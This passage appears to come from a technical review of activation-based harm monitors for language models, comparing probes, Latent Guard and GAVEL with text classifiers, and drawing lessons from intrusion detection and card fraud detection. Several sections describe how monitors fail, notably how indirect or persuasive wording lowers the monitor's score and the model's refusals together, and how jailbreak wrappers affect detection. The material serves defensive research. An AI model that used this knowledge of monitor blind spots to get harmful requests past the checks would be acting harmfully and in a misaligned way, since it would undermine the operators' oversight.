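| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Text: word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Text: sentence embeddings, linear | 0.794 | 32.7% |
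| Text: sentence embeddings, one hidden layer | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, no extra training | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |

The word-count classifier uses single words and word pairs, and gives rarer ones more weight. It ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard in every model, with an AUROC of 0.75 against a median of 0.62. The original had only 100 examples per class, so that comparison favours the word-count classifier, but giving Latent Guard the same 2,000 examples as the classifier raised its AUROC only to 0.65.

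Despite its better ranking, the word-count classifier caught only about 24% of harmful prompts at the threshold that mattered, about the same as Latent Guard and fewer than the model refused without any monitor. The probes did about as well as the sentence-embedding classifiers, which had the same training examples but no access to the monitored model.

These results look much worse than Latent Guard's original ones, partly because of the thresholds. Mishra and colleagues also set thresholds using ordinary harmless prompts. With these thresholds, a linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasion prompts and 79% of the harmful jailbreak prompts that the models had answered, which fits Zhao and colleagues' observation that the harm signal survives a jailbreak. But the probe also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, and Latent Guard flagged 30% of them.

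Llama Guard 3's poor score on persuasion prompts is also due in large part to its threshold. When Mishra and colleagues added persuasive framing to requests it had flagged, it flagged only 11% of them by default, but it still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. Its AUROC on persuasion prompts was 0.119 higher than Latent Guard's.

### Why the position before the reply does better

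Latent Guard improved when Mishra and colleagues moved it to the last token before the reply. With the original 100 examples per class, it caught a median of 43.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 32.1% for refusal. The median gain within a model was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points, because the two medians can come from different models. Latent Guard clearly beat refusal in 12 of the 15 models and was clearly worse in none.

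Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, Qwen3-8B would refuse 280 and answer 720. Latent Guard would flag about 260 of the refused prompts and 101 of the answered ones, for a total of 361. All of the gain comes from those 101 prompts, and it would be valuable if the model had carried out those requests.

Most of the replies that Mishra and colleagues counted as answers to harmful prompts probably gave no harmful help. Their rule counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. When they had another language model check 135 such answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. The activations show how close the model is to refusing, so they can outperform a yes-or-no refusal label without containing any separate judgement of harm.

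Other results also suggest that the gain comes from the model's decision. Readers built to detect refusal did about as well as Latent Guard, catching 40% to 45% of harmful prompts. Some used a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), and others contrasted prompts the model refused with prompts it answered. Training on more harm labels made probes worse at this position. With 100 examples per class, a linear probe beat refusal by 8.2 points, but with 2,000 it was 2.5 points behind. Over the same range, its $\Pi$ fell from 0.25 to 0.12.

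The pattern held across all 38 readers. Those with a $\Pi$ of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points over refusal, and the rest, all with a $\Pi$ of 0.25 or more, gained between 4 and 10.

Some of the extra catches do have value. Mishra and colleagues read the openings of 12 of the flagged replies that the rule had counted as answers, and three or four complied outright. Measuring how much of the gain is real would require judging the full replies instead of searching for phrases. But a detector that relies on the model's inclination to refuse has little to detect when the model is fully willing to help.

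### Soft wording can fool both

An operator would normally run a monitor alongside the model's refusals, so the monitor's value depends on how many harmful requests it catches among those the model answers. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured this by writing 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight attempts.

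With thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary chat prompts, Latent Guard caught 66% of the indirect requests that the model refused but only 24% of those the model answered. Latent Guard missed 261 of the 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly.

Karne found that the harm signal at the end of the instruction falls as the wording softens. For requests that the model refused when worded directly but answered when worded indirectly, the signal fell by 2.4 standard deviations. A monitor can therefore be largely independent of the model's decision, in the sense that Mishra and colleagues tested, and still miss the requests that the model fails to refuse, because soft wording lowers both the monitor's score and the chance of a refusal.

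Text classifiers had this problem too. The best missed 153 of the 344 requests, and Llama Guard 3 missed 321. Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 here, whereas Mishra and colleagues found the opposite. Karne's version of Latent Guard used different examples and a selected band of layers, and the prompts also differed, so neither study shows which is better in general.

### What activations can add to the text

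Other comparisons with text baselines have also had mixed results. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes exceeded 98% accuracy on data like their training set, but simple word-count classifiers usually exceeded 95%. The probes failed badly on new datasets. When Wang and colleagues made harmful requests harmless but kept their structure, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread", the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them.

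*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) compared class averages of activations with word counts on 11 datasets, holding out each one in turn. Both methods had a mean AUROC of 0.728. On descriptions of regulatory violations, with the sentence that gave the outcome removed, activations scored 0.783 and word counts 0.523. On a set of legal questions, activations scored 0.549 and word counts 0.865. An average over datasets can therefore hide large advantages for either method.

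In theory, activations can never contain more information about harm than the text they come from. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out this information ceiling. Let $O$ be everything the model has been given, $A = f(O)$ the activations that it computes from $O$ by a fixed procedure, and $Y$ whether the request is harmful. Then

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

meaning that for someone who already has the text, the activations add no information about $Y$. Anyone with the text and the model's weights could calculate the activations, so an unlimited text classifier could always do at least as well as an activation monitor. The argument requires the classifier to have everything the model had, including any hidden instructions.

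Real classifiers are limited, though, and the same information can be easier to use in one form than in another. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted military messages. They contain the enemy's plans, but a reader learns nothing from them without decrypting them, so computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes a similar point about embeddings, which are easier to learn from than word counts even though they contain nothing new. A language model has already done a lot of computation on the text, and a small probe can use the results. This would explain why activations worked on Ronchetti's short hallucination tests while the text lookup was close to guessing.

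Whether activations save labels or computation depends on the task. Activations didn't save labels in Mishra and colleagues' tests. With 500 examples per class, the best activation reader at the end of the instruction had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for a linear classifier on sentence embeddings. The activations caught up only at 2,000 examples per class.

The text also contained much more usable information about harm than any of these readers extracted. Mishra and colleagues gave the same prompts to Jev, a commercial decision model that works from the text and a written definition of harm. At the same false-alarm rate, Jev caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts, about twice as many as refusal did, but it needs a separate paid call for each prompt.

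Gao's results are more favourable to activations. In one test, with a threshold intended to keep false alarms below 5%, a word-based classifier caught 37.8% of high-stakes messages, an activation probe caught 50.0%, and the two together caught 64.2%. In another test, predicting whether a model would refuse, activations raised detection from 61.3% to 71.9%. Activations suit this task because an ordinary text classifier has no direct access to information about what a particular model will do. Gao cautions that these gains don't prove greater efficiency, which would require comparing the methods with equal resources or over a range of training sizes.

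### The case for trained probes

Latent Guard's poor results are mostly evidence against using class averages. With 2,000 examples per class, the linear probe's AUROC at the end of the instruction was about 0.16 higher than Latent Guard's. Mishra and colleagues found that keeping the direction between class averages but reading it at one well-chosen layer raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.741, and learning a better direction then raised it to 0.806. More than half of the improvement therefore came from no longer averaging over every layer.

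The probe needed many labeled examples to learn a direction much different from the one between the class averages. With 100 examples per class, the two directions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.975. With 2,000, the similarity was 0.32. An operator with 50 or 100 cases on each side therefore shouldn't expect training a probe to change the direction much.

The probe with 2,000 examples per class had a clear advantage over text classifiers on persuasion prompts. Its AUROC there was 0.11 higher than the linear sentence-embedding classifier's, and it was ahead in all 15 models. It also handled harmless requests containing alarming words better. When the threshold was set using only those requests, the probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did, while the embedding classifier with a hidden layer caught only 3 points more. But at that threshold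 the probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, compared with 4% for refusal.

Activation monitors also add very little overhead. Gao detected no delay from saving one layer's activations for a single request on a 7-billion-parameter model, and measured a 0.067% slowdown for batches of eight. Running a probe on those activations adds very little computation. An operator could run a probe on every request and send only the suspicious requests to a slower, better classifier, which is more realistic than replacing the classifier.

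Mishra and colleagues used one vector per prompt and no nearest-neighbour votes, so their results don't directly cover monitors such as kNNGuard and SALLIE. They also tested prompts rather than the conduct of agents, which may begin to misbehave only after the prompt.

### Labelling an archive by what the model refused

Refusals are convenient labels because the operator gets them without extra work. The original Latent Guard recipe uses them. It compares the average activations for harmful requests that the model refused with those for harmless requests that it answered. These averages differ in both harm and refusal, and the recipe leaves out most of the cases that could separate the two. If an operator used refusals as the only labels, the archive would store every successful jailbreak as benign and every wrongly refused request as harmful. For example, Gemma-3-12B refused a harmless request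 for four synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay, and Latent Guard also flagged the request just before the reply.

One step in Zhao and colleagues' method adds to the harmful examples some requests that the model answered. Mishra and colleagues found that this step made almost no difference, changing AUROC by at most 0.006. Models answer so few prompts from the usual benchmarks that, even after this step, refused requests made up at least 95% of the harmful examples for 14 of the 15 models.

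Models refuse less often when the template tokens after the instruction are removed. For Llama-3-8B, removing them raised the number of harmful requests the model appeared to answer from 39 to 226. But the share of these with which it actually complied fell from 88% to 10%, because many of the replies were incoherent.

Better labels alone won't separate harm from refusal if the monitor uses class averages of activations from just before the reply. Even with 2,000 examples per class, chosen without regard to refusal, Latent Guard's $\Pi$ on the reworded prompts was 0.41 at this position. An operator who wants a check independent of refusal should therefore start with activations from the end of the instruction. kNNGuard and SALLIE use the last token of the whole prompt, so when the prompt ends with template tokens, a match in their archives may partly reflect that the model is about to refuse.

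The labels should come from people or a separate classifier judging the request, and the archive should include harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Rewriting known cases is one way to get such requests. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, a text classifier, on harmful requests in all three wordings. The classifier then detected 98% of held-out indirect requests that the model had answered, up from 24%, but it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data reduced those false alarms to 1.1%, while detection fell to 89%.

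Karne didn't try this with an activation monitor. It should help a class-average monitor at least somewhat, because a wording style equally common in both classes shifts both averages by about the same amount and mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

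## Intrusion detection: rare attacks, false alarms and tired analysts

Companies compared live activity with records of good and bad behaviour long before language models existed. An intrusion detection system monitors a network or computer for signs of a break-in and sends alarms to analysts, who decide how to respond. The field dates from about 1980, so its users have decades of experience with rare attacks and the work of reading alarms.

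### Signatures and anomalies

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the two main strategies for detecting intrusions. Signature detection searches for behaviour that matches predefined patterns of bad behaviour. Anomaly detection learns what is normal and flags whatever differs from it.

A signature can be as simple as a list of suspicious words. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), one analyst describes a customer whose product name contained "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers try to insert into websites. Every sale set off an alarm, but the analyst couldn't switch the signature off because it also caught real attacks.

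A collection of signatures does the same job as the harmful side of a two-sided archive. It catches known attacks quickly, misses unfamiliar ones and needs frequent updates. But a signature that doesn't match produces no alert, while a nearest-neighbour vote always returns a score. The closest thing signatures have to the archive's benign side is the exceptions that analysts write for individual customers.

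Anomaly detection corresponds to monitoring with an archive of only benign cases. Early anomaly detectors often learned what was normal for one user or computer, which let them notice someone using a stolen password. The activation monitors described so far instead compare everyone's requests with the same archive. An operator could also compare each customer's requests with that customer's own history, so that a request for malware code would stand out if it came from an account normally used to translate recipes. But a new customer would have no history, and a patient attacker could build up a misleading one.

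### How rare attacks limit precision

Axelsson's main result concerns precision, the share of alarms that are real. Let $H$ mean that an event is harmful and $A$ that it sets off an alarm. An event is both harmful and flagged with probability $P(H)\,P(A \mid H)$, and both harmless and flagged with probability $P(\neg H)\,P(A \mid \neg H)$. Precision is the first of these divided by their sum, which is Bayes' rule:

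$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{P(H)\,P(A \mid H)}{P(H)\,P(A \mid H) + P(\neg H)\,P(A \mid \neg H)}$$

Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, the security officer would get two real alarms and one false one a day, a precision of about 66%. If the system detected only 70% of intrusions, precision would still be 58%. But with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, it would fall to 2% even with perfect detection.

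The same arithmetic is harsher for a large model service. Suppose it handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor detects 90% of them:

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.0009% | 90 | about 90 | 50% |

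To find the false-alarm rate $f$ that gives a chosen precision $p$, with detection rate $d$ and base rate $\pi$, the operator can rearrange Bayes' rule:

$$f = d \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For $d = 0.9$, $\pi = 0.00001$ and $p = 0.5$, this gives 0.000009, or 0.0009%. Better detection hardly helps, since at a false-alarm rate of 1%, catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 90 raises precision only from 0.09% to 0.10%.

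If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, a false-alarm rate of 1% would require more than 1,000 people working eight hours a day, while a rate of 0.0009% would require two. SALLIE's false-alarm rate of 0.5% for text on Phi-3.5 is over 500 times too high for this service.

The tests in the previous sections are also far too small to confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.0009%, which would take about 330,000 harmless requests without a single false alarm. A sample of live traffic that size would contain only about three harmful requests, so reviewers could check just the alarms instead of labeling every request.

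The limit is much looser for common problems. If 1% of the 10 million requests were off-topic, the same monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 90,000 real alarms and 99,000 false ones, so its precision would be 48%. This is another reason kNNGuard is better suited to filtering topics than to finding rare attacks.

Axelsson compared the office network's requirement of one false alarm per 100,000 events with published test results. Several systems, including both anomaly detectors, had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, while the best signature systems came close to the target. Two detectors are weak evidence against a whole approach, but network operators also made little use of anomaly detection in the following decade.

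### Why anomaly detection stayed in the laboratory

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors based on machine learning when hardly any were in use. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary email, whereas an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic. LLMScan outperformed LCF because it had labelled attacks to learn from, which fits this account.

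Sommer and Paxson also argued that errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in most uses of machine learning. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but a false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can be very expensive. For an activation monitor, the harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. Sending the request to a second classifier uses a little computation, sending it to a person takes up minutes of their time, and blocking it leaves a user without an answer. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to blocking or human review after every alarm, but a weak one to using the monitor as a first filter.

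Normal network traffic varies enormously, even over short periods. Requests to a language model probably vary at least as much, judging by kNNGuard's trouble with longer prompts and LCF's need for recalibration. Sommer and Paxson noted that network traffic is steadier in aggregate, and the same may be true of requests. An operator could track the share of each customer's requests that the monitor flags and investigate a sudden rise. This could reveal a large campaign, but probably not a single harmful request.

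Even when a detector correctly finds unusual traffic, an analyst still has to work out whether it is malicious. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. A monitor that has only benign cases in its archive faces this problem in full. An archive that also includes harmful cases narrows the gap if its matches reflect harm.

Their last objection was weak evaluation. Companies rarely shared real traffic, so researchers relied on a few old public datasets, including simulated traffic made for DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the DARPA tests that Axelsson reviewed, detection fell sharply on new attacks, but false alarms did not rise by a similar amount. Axelsson suspected that the attacks had changed between training and testing while the background traffic had stayed the same. Activation monitoring has more public data but a similar problem, because its harmless test prompts often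 come from a few collections.

Sommer and Paxson advised anomaly detection researchers to choose a narrow task and find out what their detector was responding to. Their advice implies that a benign-only archive is more likely to succeed on an internal assistant that does one kind of work than on a public chatbot.

Only two of the 20 security staff that Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed used tools based on machine learning. One lead analyst explained that such platforms learn what is normal, but people don't do the same things every day.

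### What too many alarms do to analysts

In 2013, attackers broke into the network of Target, a US retailer, and stole customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had recently spent $1.6 million on a tool to detect malware. The tool raised an alarm, which analysts in Bangalore passed to a team in Minneapolis, but that team took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm, as analysts often become after too many false ones. This loss of attention is known as alert fatigue.

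Researchers surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that handle security alarms, and interviewed 21 people in seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming and four did not. Respondents who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in centres with fewer than 20 analysts.

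The 99% in the study's title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a count. Other answers varied widely. One person reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in every 200. The study was small, and most of the centres were British and belonged to security companies. It is better evidence of how analysts experience alarms than of how many are false.

Vectra AI's *Alert fatigue explained* cites figures from larger industry reports. In one, 73% of security teams named false positives as their main detection problem, and in another, 46% of alerts were false. Vectra AI sells detection tools, and the reports may define a false positive differently than the analysts in the interviews did.

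Some of the pressure comes from how managers and customers judge the work. Some centres assess analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards closing them quickly. At companies that monitor other firms' networks, analysts tend instead to forward every suspicious alarm, because missing one could lead to a fine or make them look incompetent.

Nobody knows exactly how many false alarms an analyst will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on research from power stations, factories and ships. That research suggested most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. If so, the 50% precision in the table above is a low target.

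Reviewers also make mistakes. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely give a correct justification.

The base rate affects reviewers as well as monitors. Suppose reviewers are right 83% of the time on both real and false alarms. If half the alarms are real, 83% of those they confirm will be real. If only 1% are real, that share falls to about 5%, because the reviewers wrongly confirm so many false ones. An operator who added every confirmed alarm to the harmful side of an archive would then be adding mostly harmless requests, which would cause more false alarms. For fraud teams, correct labels can also arrive weeks late.

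### Correct alarms about harmless activity

Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts use "false positive" for two things. In a false alarm, the tool reports something that didn't happen. In a "benign trigger", the tool detects what it was built to detect, but the detected behavior or software has a legitimate purpose. For example, a signature may identify an outdated and vulnerable version of Java on a company's computers. If the company needs that version for an old program, it will ignore the alarm every time.

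They conclude that benign triggers cause most of the alarms that analysts call false positives. This conclusion is based on what analysts said rather than on a sample of alarms, but it could explain a contradiction in the research. An earlier interview study found that analysts didn't regard false positives as a major problem, perhaps because they were thinking only of alarms where the tool was wrong.

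Activation monitors will produce both false alarms and benign triggers. An alert on a harmless contract that resembles an attack only because it is long is a false alarm. If a company's security team asks for a realistic phishing email to train its staff, the alert is a benign trigger, since the monitor has correctly detected a phishing email.

A better archive or threshold can reduce false alarms, but it can't do much about benign triggers, because a criminal could send exactly the same request and produce the same activations. To tell the legitimate request from the criminal one, the operator needs information from outside the model about who is asking and what they have permission to do. For example, one team in the interviews was puzzled by a customer's heavy traffic to another company until it learned that the customer had just bought that company. Another team had to remember that a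 customer in a different country didn't work on Fridays.

Storing the training email on the benign side of a shared archive would be a mistake, because the next phishing request, possibly from a criminal, would then have a harmless case as its nearest neighbour. A separate list of permissions for each customer avoids this. The two kinds of alarm also need separate counts, because benign triggers take up reviewers' time but don't show that the monitor is inaccurate.

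### Ways to shorten the queue

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey of 119 publications and other records, describes four kinds of AI methods for reducing the number of alarms that security analysts read: filtering, triage, correlation and generative augmentation. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations*, found that research on AI in security operations relies too heavily on private datasets. This makes it hard for outsiders to check how much work the tools save.

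Grouping related alarms into one case lets a reviewer deal with them together, for example when a new customer's standard prompt sets off 10,000 alarms. But if the group contains one real attack, the reviewer may miss it by closing the case after looking at a few harmless examples. The monitoring team also has to decide whether repeated alarms within one agent's task count as one case or several.

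Grouping by account also lets evidence build up. With 90% detection and 1% false alarms, each alarm multiplies the odds that an account is harmful by 90. Suppose one account in 100,000 is harmful and sends only harmful requests. The odds that an account is harmful are about 1 to 1,100 after one alarm, 1 to 12 after two, and 7 to 1 after three. This assumes that false alarms are independent, which they often aren't. A customer who always sends long contracts could set off three false alarms in a row.

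Waiting for more evidence also gives a real attacker more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses this trade-off and proposes waiting-time policies, which fall between acting on every signal and ignoring them all.

If reviewers can handle only 200 alarms a day, ranking the alarms and reading the highest-scoring ones first is the same as raising the threshold until 200 remain. Harmful requests with lower scores go unread, and finding out how many there are takes a lot of reviewing. In the example with about 100,000 daily alarms, a random sample of 1,000 alarms would contain about one harmful request.

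Suppression switches off alarms that match a known harmless pattern, such as the outdated Java version. This removes a lot of repetitive work but creates a blind spot, which matters more once attackers learn about it. The furniture sales show how hard it can be to make an exception narrow enough. An operator can limit the risk by restricting each exception to one customer and giving it an expiry date.

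In staged review, a slower and better classifier checks the first monitor's alarms, and people see only the ones it also flags. Suppose this second stage keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. People would then see 81 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day instead of 90 and 100,000, and the slower classifier would process one request in 100. Precision would still be only 7.5%. To reach 50%, the second stage could let through only about one false alarm in 1,200.

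That will be harder than the second classifier's test results suggest, because it receives only requests that the first monitor has flagged. If the same features cause errors in both, the second stage will remove fewer false alarms. *Activation Monitoring* reports that probes and text classifiers make uncorrelated errors, which is encouraging. But every stage adds misses, and the second never receives the harmful requests that the first lets through.

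### GAVEL: rules built from small concepts

The analysts in the interviews had little trust in tools that gave no reason for an alarm, and more in rules they had written themselves that combined several signals. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) applies rules of this kind to activations. It is modelled on the security community's practice of sharing detection rules for tools such as Snort, which monitors network traffic, and YARA, which identifies malware.

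GAVEL doesn't look for "phishing" directly. It detects 23 smaller concepts, such as creating content, making a threat or telling someone to click a link, and then combines them with logical rules. The rule for phishing is

$$\text{create content} \land (\text{click} \lor \text{provide} \lor \text{personal information})$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". "Provide" means telling someone to hand something over. The rule fires if the model is writing content and at least one of the three other concepts is also present.

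To teach GAVEL a concept, Rozenfeld and colleagues collect short example sentences and ask the monitored model to revise each one while thinking about the concept. As the model writes, they record the attention outputs of its middle and later layers. A small neural network, trained on about 300 examples per concept, then estimates which concepts are present in each token. GAVEL is therefore a set of trained detectors rather than an archive lookup, though an operator could apply similar rules to lookups in a separate archive for each concept.

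GAVEL normally keeps a record of every concept that has appeared in a conversation. This should help with dilution, since adding harmless text doesn't erase a concept already detected. But unrelated parts of a conversation can also combine to satisfy a rule. A user might ask where to click in a spreadsheet and ten turns later ask for a poem, which would satisfy the phishing rule.

Operators who want a score instead of a yes-or-no answer can use the geometric mean of the concepts' probabilities. For a rule that needs all of $k$ concepts,

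$$S = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(c_i)\right)^{1/k}$$

The score is a geometric mean, which penalises a missing concept more heavily than an ordinary average does. If two concepts both have a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9. If one probability drops to 0.1, the score drops to 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, each with 100 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. The most informative comparison is with a classifier that used the same kind of activations but learned each kind of misuse as a whole. These are the false-alarm rates on Mistral-7B:

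| Harmless conversations | Whole-category classifier | GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Related to phishing | 35% | 0% |
| Related to elections | 12% | 2% |
| Mean of all nine related sets | 7% | under 1% |
| UltraChat, general requests to a chatbot | 3% | 8.8% |
| DialogSum, everyday dialogues | 0% | 0.8% |

For phishing, the classifier's precision works out at about 36% at the test's mix of harmful and harmless conversations, while GAVEL's is close to 100%. GAVEL still catches 95% of the phishing. But it raises more false alarms than the classifier on ordinary conversations. On a service with a million conversations a day like those in UltraChat, GAVEL would raise 88,000 false alarms a day.

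The rules themselves probably explain much of this. People often ask chatbots to write things, so "create content" will usually be present. The phishing rule needs only one more concept, so a shop's newsletter with a link to click would qualify. The rule for elections requires only content creation and electoral politics, which describes any article about an election. An operator may want to ban such articles, but the rule would then be enforcing a policy rather than detecting harm.

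Some of the low false-alarm rates also vary between experiments. For online shopping scams, the rate is 0% in the main comparison, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in the experiment used to choose the type of activation. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the test conversations, so real conversations may be harder.

GAVEL gives analysts the reasons they want for an alarm. A reviewer can see which rule fired and which tokens triggered each concept, and can tighten the rule without retraining the detector. Adding a concept still requires new examples and retraining. The examples and rules are plain text, so operators of different models can share them, which they can't usefully do with an archive of vectors. Each operator must still train a detector on their own model.

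Sharing also lets a badly written rule cause false alarms at many companies. Rozenfeld and colleagues offer a tool that writes concepts and rules automatically. On existing benchmarks, the tool's rules detected 97% of political-risk cases and 76% of phishing cases, but Rozenfeld and colleagues reported no false-alarm rates for them. An operator would need to run each borrowed rule on their own traffic before letting it send alarms.

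## Card fraud detection: late labels and changing behaviour

Card companies usually find out about the frauds they miss, whereas security analysts may never find out about a missed intrusion. Customers see the charges and complain, but a complaint can arrive weeks later, and by then the thieves may have changed their methods. Fraud teams have therefore had to learn to update their detectors with late and incomplete labels, and anyone running an activation archive faces the same task.

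### How a payment gets its label

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe five layers of control, modelled on the system their industrial partner runs. First, the payment terminal checks details such as the PIN and the balance. Blocking rules, which investigators write by hand, then refuse obvious frauds, such as any online payment to an unsecured website. These rules must be very precise because every false alarm blocks a real customer's payment.

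Payments that pass both layers go through, and the remaining layers look for fraud afterwards. The system adds details of the cardholder's habits, such as average spending and the location of recent purchases. Hand-written rules use these details to score payments. For example, a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent gets a score of 0.95. A trained classifier also scores each payment and can find combinations that no rule covers.

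In the last layer, investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards and ask whether the payments were theirs. In the study they could check 100 cards a day, while the larger dataset averaged about 185,000 payments a day. Only these checks produce labels quickly. For all other payments, the company waits for customers to dispute a charge. After perhaps a month, it treats undisputed payments as genuine, although some are frauds that the customer never noticed.

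### Learning only from flagged cases

Suppose thieves start making small purchases at petrol stations and the classifier gives these low scores. Investigators don't phone those cardholders, so the next day's quick labels include none of the new frauds. Retraining on those labels won't raise the scores, so the classifier keeps missing these frauds until cardholders dispute the charges.

A standard correction for this bias is to give less weight to the cases that the detector was most likely to select, but it didn't help here. Among the 100 cards checked each day, a classifier trained on investigators' findings found 32 fraudulent ones without the correction and 26 with it. The corrected version also used a different kind of decision tree, which may explain part of the difference. But Dal Pozzolo and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, that the cases given less weight are also the most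 likely to be fraudulent.

An archive that an operator fills from its own alarms would also lack the attacks those alarms missed, and the gap would probably last longer than in card fraud, because someone who gets a phishing email out of a chatbot has no reason to report it, and the victims may never learn that a model wrote it. If the operator copied the card company's rule and stored every unreported request as benign after a month, the missed attacks would be labelled benign. The next variant would then have them as its nearest neighbours, so each miss would make another more likely.

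The archive's benign examples would also be unrepresentative if they were all false alarms that reviewers had cleared. The monitor would have flagged every one of them, so the archive would lack ordinary requests that raise no alarm.

### Keeping quick and late labels apart

The study used two sets of online payments by European cardholders, one with 21.8 million payments over 136 days and the other with 54.8 million over 296 days. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent. In the main experiment, late labels arrived after exactly a week, a more optimistic assumption than a month.

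Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on 15 days of investigators' findings and another on eight days of late labels, then averaged their fraud probabilities:

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2} P_{\text{findings}}(\text{fraud} \mid x) + \tfrac{1}{2} P_{\text{late}}(\text{fraud} \mid x)$$

These are the daily averages on the larger dataset:

| Training data | Fraudulent cards among the 100 checked | AUROC |
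|---|---|---|
| Findings and late labels, separate classifiers | 37 | 0.94 |
| Findings only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Correct labels for every payment in the past week | 30 | 0.96 |
| Findings and late labels, one pooled classifier | 25 | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 25 | 0.94 |

The separate and pooled versions use the same labelled payments. According to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, pooling does worse because the late labels vastly outnumber the investigators' findings. Those findings are more useful for choosing alerts because they are recent and come from the suspicious payments that the classifier has to tell apart.

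A fraud team that chose a classifier by AUROC would have made the wrong choice. The classifier with correct labels for everything, which no real company could build, has the highest AUROC but finds fewer fraudulent cards than the separate classifiers. The classifier trained only on findings has the lowest AUROC but finds the second most fraudulent cards.

AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks all payments, but investigators see only the top of the list. If 0.24% of a day's 185,000 payments are fraudulent, and a classifier puts 100 genuine payments first and ranks the rest perfectly, its AUROC is 0.9995. A team that can check only 100 payments that day will still find no fraud.

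Precision among the top alerts can't be high on a day with little fraud. If only 50 cards are fraudulent and investigators check 100, precision can't exceed 50%. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore also divide it by the best possible value, so finding 40 of the 50 cards gives 0.8 instead of 0.4. Precision also depends on whether it is calculated over cards or payments. The separate classifiers had a precision of 77% over payments, because several frauds on one card each counted as a success.

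### Checking some cases that nobody flagged

Random checks can reveal what the detector misses. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer learning which claims are fraudulent. The chance of fraud depended on two characteristics, each between 0 and 1 and each with a true weight of 1. When the insurer always investigated the most suspicious claim, it kept choosing claims where both characteristics were 1. The insurer could estimate only the sum of the two weights from those claims, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit as well as 1 and 1. After 1,000 investigations, the estimates had settled on the wrong values.

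When the insurer instead chose claims at random, giving more suspicious ones a higher chance of being picked, the estimates converged to the right values. The simulation is very simple, but it shows that collecting more labels doesn't help if they all come from the same kind of case.

Each random check takes time that could go to a likely fraud, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests for random checks. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues measured the effect of such checks on 12 million payments over 60 days in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018). Using five of the 100 daily checks on random payments lowered precision, though a two-month test may be too short to show the benefits.

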